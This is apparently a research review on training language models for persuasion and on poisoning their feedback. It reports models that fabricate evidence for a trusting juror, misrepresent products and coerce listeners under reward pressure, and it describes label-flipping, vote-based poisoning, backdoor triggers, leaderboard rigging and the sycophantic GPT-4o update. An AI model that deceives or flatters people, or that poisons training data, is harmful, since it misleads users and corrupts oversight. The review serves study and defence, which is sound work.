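### Choosing the most persuasive reply

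The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In its three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these people and a control group that had no such conversation. After a month, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

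The researchers used conversations from the first experiment to make models more persuasive in two ways. One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The other used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third experiment, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

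The reward model picked the best of 12 replies, a method called best-of-N selection. This didn't alter the persuading model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so without the reward model the persuader would go back to its old behaviour. Selecting from 12 replies can also make any kind of reply at most 12 times as common, which limits how far the system can move towards arguments that the original model rarely produced.

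Selection increased the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 percentage points on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Imitation added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. In commercial models, selection made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, a weighted average of 0.63 points across the two. The researchers suggest that commercial models may write more uniform replies, which would give the reward model less variety to choose from.

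### What happened to accuracy

GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the automatic ones at 0.84. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. That share changed by method:

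| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| OpenAI's newer GPT-4o (March 2025) compared with its older one (August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Prompt to argue with facts, GPT-4o of March 2025 | +2.29 (average for all models) | −16 |
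| Same prompt, GPT-4.5 | as above | −14 and −10 in two experiments |

The reward model reduced accuracy modestly, adding about one inaccurate claim in every 45. The largest drops in accuracy came from a prompt that told models to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence, and from changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o for its own reasons. The researchers couldn't see what those changes were, so that drop is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding persuasion.

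Imitation made the open models more accurate, perhaps because many of the conversations they copied came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Training on persuasive material therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Persuasive models may make more false claims because they make more claims overall. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the idea that false claims themselves persuade people. Across the eight prompts they tried, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones didn't predict any further persuasion.

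They also picked out the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. These contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in a typical conversation. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, and between 15 and 16 accurate claims instead of about five.

To test directly whether lying makes a model more persuasive, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary prompt to use facts. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected an advantage from lying.

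The number of claims probably doesn't explain the reward model's success either. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation with the open models, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rest must come from which claims the reward model chose or how they were presented, unless 0.30, an estimate from comparing prompts, is too low for selected replies.

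*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence on volume with human audiences. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The systems were prompted to provide information but not trained to persuade. They moved opinions 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, although the debaters had chosen and researched the topics and earned bonuses for persuading people. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

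The final experiment measured actions instead of opinions. AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children. The researchers didn't train anything on the donations. But a developer could reward a model based on whether people donated or how much they gave, which is close to the reward a seller would use.

### Training for sales, votes and likes

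El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to persuade simulated audiences. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: writing a sales pitch for an electronics product, a campaign message for a candidate, and a social media post about a news article. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the message that most of the simulated people chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages.

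The trained models usually won more than half of their contests against their original versions. The best sales result was a win rate of 56.3%, compared with 50% if training had changed nothing. GPT-4o then checked each message for faults against the product description, biography or article it was based on.

| Fault | Model | Before training | After imitating winners | After also predicting comments |
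|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The trained models had instructions to stay truthful, but one described a watch case as silicone in a sales pitch, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll from 78 to 80 in a post about a bombing.

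The paper's summary reports these changes as percentages of small starting rates, which makes them look dramatic. Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose 57%, from about 9 to 15 of 1,024 pitches, and its sales barely improved in that run. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama under two different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the method that raised misrepresentation by 14.0% raised sales by 5.9%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

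Choosing the better of two messages can make a fault at most twice as common among the messages used for training as among all the messages the model wrote. The rate of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts more than doubled, so the audience's preference for false posts probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Training on its own output may also have changed how the model wrote, for instance by making its posts more specific.

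Sales training made the Llama model's product descriptions more appealing to people, who preferred the trained model's version to the original model's in 520 of 925 pairs. That share, 56.2%, was almost exactly the one predicted using simulated customers. But misrepresentation had risen by only about three pitches in a thousand, far too few to explain a preference six points above an even split. Most of the extra appeal must therefore have come from pitches that the judge rated as accurate.

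GPT-4o's fault-finding matched human judgement in 88 of 100 cases. The results depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the simulated people's biographies with basic facts such as age and income, misrepresentation in sales and populist campaign language still rose on average, but campaign disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

### A prosecutor rewarded for guilty verdicts

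The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which trained models harder and could count fabrications more precisely. The study built a game from 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence. One model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to convince a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant was guilty. Any claim of evidence that wasn't on the list counted as a fabrication.

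After each round, the juror stated the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus its starting probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The researchers trained versions of Qwen with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps on 1,121 trials and kept 100 trials for testing. One kind of juror began at 50%, while the other, which the researchers call stubborn, began at 10% and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

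With the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.90. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a nonexistent handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub, although the trial was held no later than 1913.

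The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but training still increased misrepresentation of real evidence and what the researchers call belief coercion, such as telling the juror what probability to report. Fabrication appeared in nearly every trial against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials against the neutral juror. The stubborn juror was told to give weight only to specific, well-supported proof, and a prosecutor with little evidence could most easily supply that by inventing it.

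The juror was also told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A human juror would probably have doubted the surveillance video. The experiment therefore shows what training does when the listener trusts the speaker's facts, which is also the position of a customer who can't check a product's claims. It doesn't show how much of the invented evidence a sceptical audience would believe.

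Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models outside the courtroom, as a house seller trying to get a buyer to visit and as a nutritionist advising a patient. The researchers set each of the house's five features, such as a garage or a garden, as present or absent, and the nutritionist had five claims about energy, some true and some false. In both settings, both models fabricated substantially more than before training, and the larger one more than twice as much. The nutrition test is narrow because its 28 games all use the same five claims.

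These results are much worse than El and Zou's, although the models were of similar size. El and Zou trained their models in a single pass over a set of winning messages, while Wei and colleagues rewarded the size of the shift over 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, which applied much more optimisation pressure. The juror was also trusting, so invented claims rarely lowered the reward.

### Lying or failing to notice

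A model that makes a fabricated claim may be lying, or it may have lost track of what was on the list. To try to separate the two, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, and asked the model at each stage whether those claims were true. One version of the question gave only the case and its evidence. The other replayed the trial up to the moment before the fabricated claim, then had the judge interrupt with the question, which the model had to answer truthfully for the record.

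Claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false than those invented early, so the inventions had become more blatant. But as training went on, the models got worse at recognising the same claims as false. They also made more mistakes when the judge asked in the middle of the trial. The researchers conclude that some fabrication is deception and some is hallucination, in which the model treats an unsupported claim as part of the record.

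Answers to the questions asked outside the trial are better evidence of hallucination, since nothing in those questions rewards a false answer. Answers to the judge's question are harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to keep a juror convinced may also lie to a judge to defend what it made up. The higher error rate in the trial could therefore reflect confusion under pressure, as the researchers suggest, or more deception.

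### Can persuasion be honest?

One could object that a reward for persuasion should strengthen good arguments too, since lawyers, doctors and charities persuade people with accurate arguments every day. The courtroom results partly support this. Wei and colleagues sorted 42 persuasion strategies into 31 acceptable ones and 11 misaligned ones, and measured how strongly each was associated with the juror's final belief in 8,800 trials. They first controlled for differences between cases, models and prompts, since a strategy might otherwise look effective only because it appeared in trials with strong evidence.

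Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with conviction. Several acceptable strategies were too, including logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point for judging later information). A prosecutor could therefore earn a high reward honestly, but the reward did not favor honesty, and the models learned whichever strategies were rewarded and easy to find.

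These are correlations, so they don't show how well a prosecutor would do using only honest strategies. "Honest" here means on the acceptable list, which includes time pressure, scarcity and appeals to what the listener already believes. None of these requires a false statement, but many people would object to a salesperson using them.

Economists have a theory of persuasion in which the persuader can't lie. In Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow set out in 2011, a sender chooses in advance what information to produce and the receiver knows how the sender chose. Suppose that 30% of supplements work, and that customers know this and buy only if the chance is at least 50%. If the seller told them the truth about each product, they would buy 30% of them. The seller instead commissions a study that always favours a supplement that works and favours a useless one three times in seven.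 Good results then appear for

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of all products. A customer who sees one works out, correctly, that the chance is 0.3/0.6, or 50%, and buys. Sales double without a false statement, and half of the products sold are useless.

The theory also implies that honest persuasion can't change a receiver's average belief if the receiver knows the sender's method and reasons correctly. In this example, customers believe 50% after a good result and 0% after a bad one, so their average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, where it started. A reward for shifting such a customer's belief would therefore average zero over many products. The stubborn juror moved from 10% to about 96% on average, although the prosecutor argued for conviction in every trial. Unless 10% was far too low a starting point, a juror who allowed for the prosecutor's motives couldn't have moved so far, so much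 of the reward came from the juror's trust.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used the theory to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A second model acted as the listener and gave its opinion of a disputed claim on a seven-point scale. In three-round conversations, training raised the average shift in the listener's opinion from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and most of the gains carried over to other listeners. Cheng and You describe their framework as truthful persuasion that improves welfare. The most common strategies they found were evidence, credibility and the impact of the issue.

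The models' reward depended only on the listener's final position. The theory assumes that the sender can't misreport what the study found, but a language model can write anything. The trained models in the courtroom game supplied plenty of evidence, but labeling something "evidence" doesn't establish that it exists. Honest persuasion can earn a high reward, but the reward has to penalize fabrication.

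### Attempts to keep the prosecutor honest

Wei and colleagues tested three ways of doing this against the stubborn juror. The first was to teach the model which strategies were acceptable before training it to persuade. They listed all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbade the misaligned ones. In some versions, they also trained the model on 614 conversations that contained no misaligned strategies, written either by the model itself or by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

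| Preparation | Misaligned strategies per trial, 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Rules and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% | −16.4% |

These gains mostly disappeared once training rewarded the juror's belief, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better. The rules in the prompt did not affect the reward, and in some cases the written reasoning listed the forbidden strategies correctly but the argument that followed used them anyway.

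In the second approach, another model read each trial and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every misaligned strategy it found. Since the juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, three such strategies cancelled even the largest possible gain. After 200 steps, the penalty had cut misaligned strategies by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger one. With GPT-5.4-mini's examples first, the cuts were 72.1% and 60.5%.

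The penalty made the gains in persuasion smaller. With the penalty alone, the shift in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with 76% and 132% for the unpenalised models, which had a plainer prompt. Adding examples from GPT-5.4-mini raised the growth to 31.0% and 48.5%. The researchers report that the best combination balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, OpenAI models that they hadn't trained for the game.

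Most of the improvement came from less coercion. Invention and distortion were harder to remove, perhaps partly because the penalty applied only once per trial to each kind of strategy, so inventing more facts after the first didn't increase it. Penalizing every fabricated claim would fix this, but the researchers didn't report testing that.

The same model issued the penalties and later counted the misaligned strategies, so the prosecutor could have learned to avoid detection. Human reviewers agreed with the model's verdicts 95% of the time on a sample of 30 trials, including some from penalised models. This is reassuring, although the reviewers had already seen the verdicts they were checking. The overall pattern also held when a different model played the juror.

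The third approach trained the models to recognise fabricated claims while they trained for persuasion. They became almost perfect at recognising fabrication but used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before. This weakens the idea that the prosecutors invented evidence mainly because they didn't notice they were doing it. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without making the models much better at spotting fabrication.

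### How close this comes to social engineering

These remedies suit a developer who wants honest persuasion and accepts a weaker persuader. An evaluator who wants deception would leave the penalty out, and so the unpenalised prosecutor is the nearest published picture of what such an evaluator would get. Each study still differs from social engineering in an important way:

| Study | What earned the reward | How it differs from social engineering |
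|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Predicted change in a real person's political opinion | Selected replies without changing weights, and asked nobody for information or access |
| El and Zou | The choice of a simulated audience | Changed weights, but the losses to customers were hypothetical |
| Cheng and You | A simulated listener's stance | Concerned opinions, and had no measure of deception in the reward |
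| Wei and colleagues | A simulated juror's belief in guilt | Counted deception directly, but the juror had orders to trust the evidence |

None of these experiments combines a real person as the target, a harmful act as the goal and a model whose weights adapt to success. Real targets can also hang up, ask a colleague or report the attempt, and a reward based only on the final outcome would rarely show which message made them suspicious.

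Some results nevertheless suggest that the obstacles are modest. With the help of a reward model, an 8-billion-parameter open model, small enough for many people to run themselves, became as persuasive as a leading commercial model of 2024. El and Zou's simulated customers predicted real people's choices well, at least for product descriptions, so a trainer might not need thousands of human targets. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that training works better when the reward follows a simulated listener's beliefs during the conversation instead of only its outcome. The trained model learned to find out the listener's position before trying to change it. This finding concerns persuasion in general, but it suggests that sparse feedback is less of an obstacle.

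Tailoring political messages to the listener may matter less than people fear. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), giving a model personal information about its listener added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average, and never more than one point. These results are a poor guide to deceiving a particular person into granting access, which may depend much more on personal details. In the experiments with simulated users' votes, models did learn to treat vulnerable people differently.

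Commercial services can block some of this training. El and Zou report that OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election messages, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media engagement. An evaluator who trains an open model on their own computers faces no such check. An evaluator who can't train a system would have to corrupt the ratings that someone else collects.

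## Experiments with raters who mislead the training on purpose

Feedback poisoning means giving false ratings on purpose to change what a system learns. The poisoner doesn't need access to the model's weights or the training code. The example of the sellers who ranked a rambling reply above an accurate one showed why misreporting can, in theory, benefit a rater. Its effect in practice depends on which ratings the poisoner can influence.

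| Poisoner | What they control | Whose system they affect |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | The label, on questions and answers that the developer assigns | The developer's |
| Ordinary user | The question and the vote, but not the wording of the answer | The provider's, for all its users |
| Contributor to a public preference data set | The question, both answers and the label | That of anyone who trains on the data |
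| Voter on a public leaderboard | The question, and the choice between two unnamed systems | The ranking, and the system of any developer who trains on the votes |

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a dishonest rater who can change only the label "arguably the most realistic scenario". Such a rater doesn't choose the prompts. Each of OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors ranked answers to only about 825 prompts, if they shared the work evenly, and one who sold cold supplements could have promoted them only when a question about colds came up. Developers can also check raters with gold items, but a rater who lies about one topic will get most of those right.

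An ordinary user has no such wait, because users choose their own questions and can ask the same one hundreds of times.

### Votes from a single user

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user's votes could teach a model something false that it would then repeat to other people. The attacker could ask the model anything and vote its answers up or down, but couldn't write the answers.

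The researchers used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on a second open model, Qwen 2.5-7B. In the main tests, they trained the model on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 1,800 came from a public data set and stood in for honest users' ratings, and the attacker supplied the other 200. The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which Williams and colleagues had also used for thumbs-up votes.

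Afterwards the researchers asked the model questions without any of the attacker's wording. Most of these offered a choice between a true statement and a false one. The share of answers that treated an invented animal called a "wag" as real rose from 5% to 51% in one version of the attack and to 65% in another. The share that endorsed false financial news, such as a stock market crash that never happened, rose from 34% to 80.7%.

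The researchers also used votes to favour insecure code that skipped a check on a website's identity, exposing users' data to interception. The model chose the insecure version in 53% of two-way choices, close to an even split. But it wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks, which is more worrying because programmers ask for code this way.

The attack was much less effective at teaching the model false facts when questions were open-ended. When the researchers asked what a wag was without offering options, the model went back to its original answer. This happened with data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, even when the attacker supplied up to 40% of them. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, 16% of open-ended answers contained the false claim. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce a habit the model already has, such as a common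 coding shortcut, than to override facts it has already learned.

A few hundred votes changed which option the model picked in multiple-choice questions about the invented facts, but rarely changed its answers to open-ended questions. Much of this gap came from the attacker's limited access. When the researchers wrote the false answers directly into the training data, the model gave them in 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open-ended ones.

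Training with DPO produced a much smaller effect than the main result, about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The researchers nevertheless call the two results comparable.

A provider's routine tests would probably have missed the change. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same in every condition, since a model can describe wags as real and still answer questions about history and mathematics as well as before.

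### What the experiment assumes about the provider

The researchers assembled the voting data themselves, without real users or a commercial system. They assumed that the provider trains on both the votes and the questions behind them, accepts any number of votes from one account, and does not remove suspicious data. In the main tests, one user supplied a tenth of the training data.

Hillel and colleagues checked whether a user could get a model to produce the false statements at all, since a vote can reinforce only what the model has written. Qwen produced them in about 47% of attempts, Zephyr in 68% and GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model, in 43%. GPT-5's ability to follow instructions therefore did not protect it at this step. The researchers acknowledge that commercial providers may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate, and say they have contacted the major providers.

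The most important assumption concerns one user's share of the votes, which would normally be tiny because a large provider collects far more than 2,000. The researchers therefore tested 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, and the model still endorsed the false financial news 73% of the time. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of false ratings, not on their share. They also cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues that found that poisoning attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of false examples, regardless of the size of the training data.

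Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues in which the number of false comparisons an attacker must add to a data set grows in proportion to the data set's size. If that is right, an attack that takes 100 false ratings among 10,000 would take 10,000 among a million, too many for one person to supply unnoticed.

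### Why a lie about one topic needs few labels

The two results may be compatible, because dishonest raters, like a biased minority, have to outvote only the honest ratings on the same question. Suppose a data set contains 100 honest comparisons between replies that say a supplement prevents colds and replies that say no trial shows it. Raters chose the accurate reply 70 times and the false one 30 times. An attacker who adds 41 votes for the false reply gives it a majority of 71 to 70. An attacker who can reverse existing labels needs to change only 21, because each reversal moves a vote from the accurate reply to the false one.

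The attacker's 41 votes would have about the same effect whether the rest of the data set held 10,000 comparisons about cooking and tax law or a million, where they would be 0.004% of the total. But if the number of honest comparisons about the supplement rose from 100 to 1,000, the attacker would need 401 votes instead of 41. If the data set grew evenly across topics, the number of false ratings needed would therefore grow in proportion, as Nika and colleagues' theory predicts, but it would not if the data set grew only in unrelated topics.

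The MIT test probably did the second kind of diluting. Its honest ratings came from a general-purpose data set that presumably contained little about that day's stock market and nothing about wags. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest ratings failed to cancel the false ones because the two kinds moved the model in unrelated directions. On a question that many real users ask and can judge, honest votes would counteract false ones. The danger is greatest for obscure claims, where the attacker may be the only voter and has to outweigh only what the model learned before the voting.

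Yang and colleagues give a geometric version of this argument for a simplified form of DPO. In their model, reversing a label pushes the result by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever state the training has reached. If each reversal has strength 1 and the attacker needs a total push of R, no attack with K reversals can succeed when

R² > K + μK(K − 1).

The number μ measures how closely the two most similar comparisons in the data push the model in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 reversals, the largest possible push is 10 (the square root of 100) when μ = 0, but it can reach 100 when μ = 1. A hundred false labels about one supplement can therefore move the model ten times as far as a hundred scattered over unrelated topics. It would take 10,000 scattered labels to match them.

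The attacker needs a push, R, equal to the resistance from the honest data. Comparisons unrelated to the target don't add to that resistance. The attacker needs only a small push to make a system slightly wrong about one product, but a large one to make it dishonest in general.

### Altered comparisons in preference data sets

Early research on poisoned preference data considered attackers who had more control than a voter. Studies such as Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) examined backdoors, in which a hidden cue switches on unwanted behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses false comparisons to teach the reward model to prefer answers that comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appears. Tests that never include the trigger would miss the problem. According to Hillel and colleagues, most of the earlier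 work changed a model's style or planted such triggers, and studies of preference data typically assumed that the attacker controlled both the question and the answer.

Later studies examined how little an attacker has to change. The method in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* starts from a planned set of false labels and looks for a smaller set that produces the same reward model. The number of false labels in a data set is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do.

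Yang and colleagues used real comparisons from a public data set, Stanford Human Preferences. They used a much simpler model than a language model, one whose preferences are weighted sums of known features. They chose a few labels to reverse and calculated the model that would result. They then tested whether their algorithms, given only the data and that model as the target, could work out which labels to reverse.

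In one test, reaching the target model required reversing 7 of 50 labels (14%), and both algorithms identified exactly those seven. The model trained on the altered labels was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the target. In a larger test involving 10 of 401 labels (2.5%), the faster algorithm did better when the comparisons had little in common with one another.

These targets were reachable because the researchers built them from reversals they had already chosen. The results show that someone who can see the whole data set can find the few labels that matter, but they don't show that changing those labels would mislead anyone who used the model. A person who publishes or maintains a data set could see all of it, but a lone paid rater couldn't.

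The tests didn't include quality checks. A 2.5% change would probably be hard to catch by checking agreement between raters, because honest raters disagree far more than that. Deliberate reversals also differ from the random ones in Wu's label-corruption test, which mostly weakened the reward signal without biasing it in any particular direction.

### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, publicly ranks AI systems based on its visitors' votes. Each visitor compares answers from two systems, and the site names the systems only after the visitor has voted. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, as in reward model training, but it scores whole systems instead of single answers.

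The anonymity is meant to prevent people from voting for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and four universities report that a simple program could identify which system had written an answer with more than 95% accuracy. They then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate a rigged leaderboard, without touching the real one. These are some of their estimates for raising a model's rank:

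| Model | Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker has to enter far more prompts than votes because the favoured model rarely comes up. The site could detect this, since an account that enters thousands of prompts and seldom votes looks unusual. The researchers estimate that an attack on a site without defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the identification program. Refusing to count repeated prompts would raise the cost by about $2.20 per prompt. If that increase applied to every prompt, moving the Gemini model from second to first would cost about $99,000.

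Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that rigging can be more efficient if the rigger also votes when the favoured model does not appear, because the scores of all the models are linked. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 new votes, this strategy raised a model by about ten places, compared with four for voting only when the model appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. The paper also reports that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

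Defences worked better against crude riggers than careful ones. Suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest strategy. But a rigger who sometimes voted like everyone else mostly escaped a test for unusual voting patterns. Discarding votes that contradicted a strong favourite reduced the gain, yet the best strategies still raised the model by at least six places.

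The Google-led team worked with Chatbot Arena on its defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast users could vote and a system for detecting malicious accounts, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Another proposal was to publish slightly inaccurate rankings, so that riggers who copied the public order to look normal could be detected. Larger inaccuracies made riggers easier to detect but made the ranking less useful to everyone else. The researchers conclude that such measures raise the cost of rigging but can't stop someone who can afford to hire many real people.

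A few votes can also affect a ranking without any rigging. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes how researchers at MIT and IBM Research changed which model ranked first by removing 2 of 57,477 ratings. They searched the full data for the most influential ratings, which an outside voter can't do, so the result is stronger evidence that the top models were close than that the ranking is easy to rig.

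### From a rigged vote to a trained model

Leaderboard votes are used to train models as well as to rank them. One of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment was trained on Chatbot Arena data. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 3 million votes and says that each has shaped the "performance and development" of AI. Cohere, an AI company, reports that developers of proprietary models receive 62.8% of the site's data, and estimates that training on the data can significantly improve a model's rank. Its study also accuses the site's operators of favouring large companies. The Decoder reports that the operators reject the study's conclusions.

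Neither of the vote-rigging studies trained a model on rigged votes. Rigged votes would probably affect training differently from a planted falsehood, because a rigger votes for a system whatever it says. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to favour that system's style, along with its mistakes. Several hundred votes among millions would probably not change a general reward model much, even if they could decide a close race for first place. A voter who wanted to plant a claim could ask about one topic, as in the MIT experiment, but could reward the claim only if one of the two systems made it.

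### How realistic the threat is

Real providers are probably better guarded than the one in the MIT study. A hundred votes from one account on the same obscure subject are easy to spot, and a cap on each person's votes in training would remove most of them. An attacker could spread the votes across many accounts, as on the leaderboards, but that takes more resources and goes beyond what an ordinary user could do with one account. Providers may also use votes as one signal among several, which would reduce the effect of dishonest ones.

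Some kinds of training use no votes that raters could falsify. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that when an automatic rule scores the answers, for example by checking a sum, the training uses no outside preference labels. This protects the training only if the developer controls the computers that generate the answers, since other researchers have poisoned such training when untrusted participants supplied the answers. It also works only for questions that a rule can check, which excludes most medical advice.

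Providers rarely publish how they filter and weight votes or how often they retrain. This secrecy makes an attack harder to plan, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the MIT study's assumptions hold for any commercial product.

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a falsehood in a commercial AI system through ratings. Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to rig its leaderboard. One person has since publicly claimed to have rigged it with automated votes to win bets on the rankings. The site's operators disputed that the votes had got past their defences, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

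Such bets give outsiders a motive to manipulate rankings. In *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* (2026), Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, describes a market that will pay out according to which company tops Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December 2026. Castle reports no confirmed rigging of Arena and says the present cost of rigging it can't be determined from the published simulations. In its closest real example, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of one song in June 2026, but only after a betting market had paid out on the song's false number-one position. Nobody has shown that the bettors were behind the streams.

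The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A planted falsehood would look to users like any other chatbot mistake, and only the provider has the votes that could be used to trace it.

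## What deployed systems and rating workforces show

Outsiders rarely see the ratings behind a commercial AI system, so evidence from deployed products comes mostly from companies' accounts of their own failures, leaked instructions, interviews with raters, and government rules on what AI systems may say. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

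### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a reporter for Fortune (2025) asked it for feedback on ideas for an outline, it called them "amazing" and "a game-changer". The reporter enjoyed the praise, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate.

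By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

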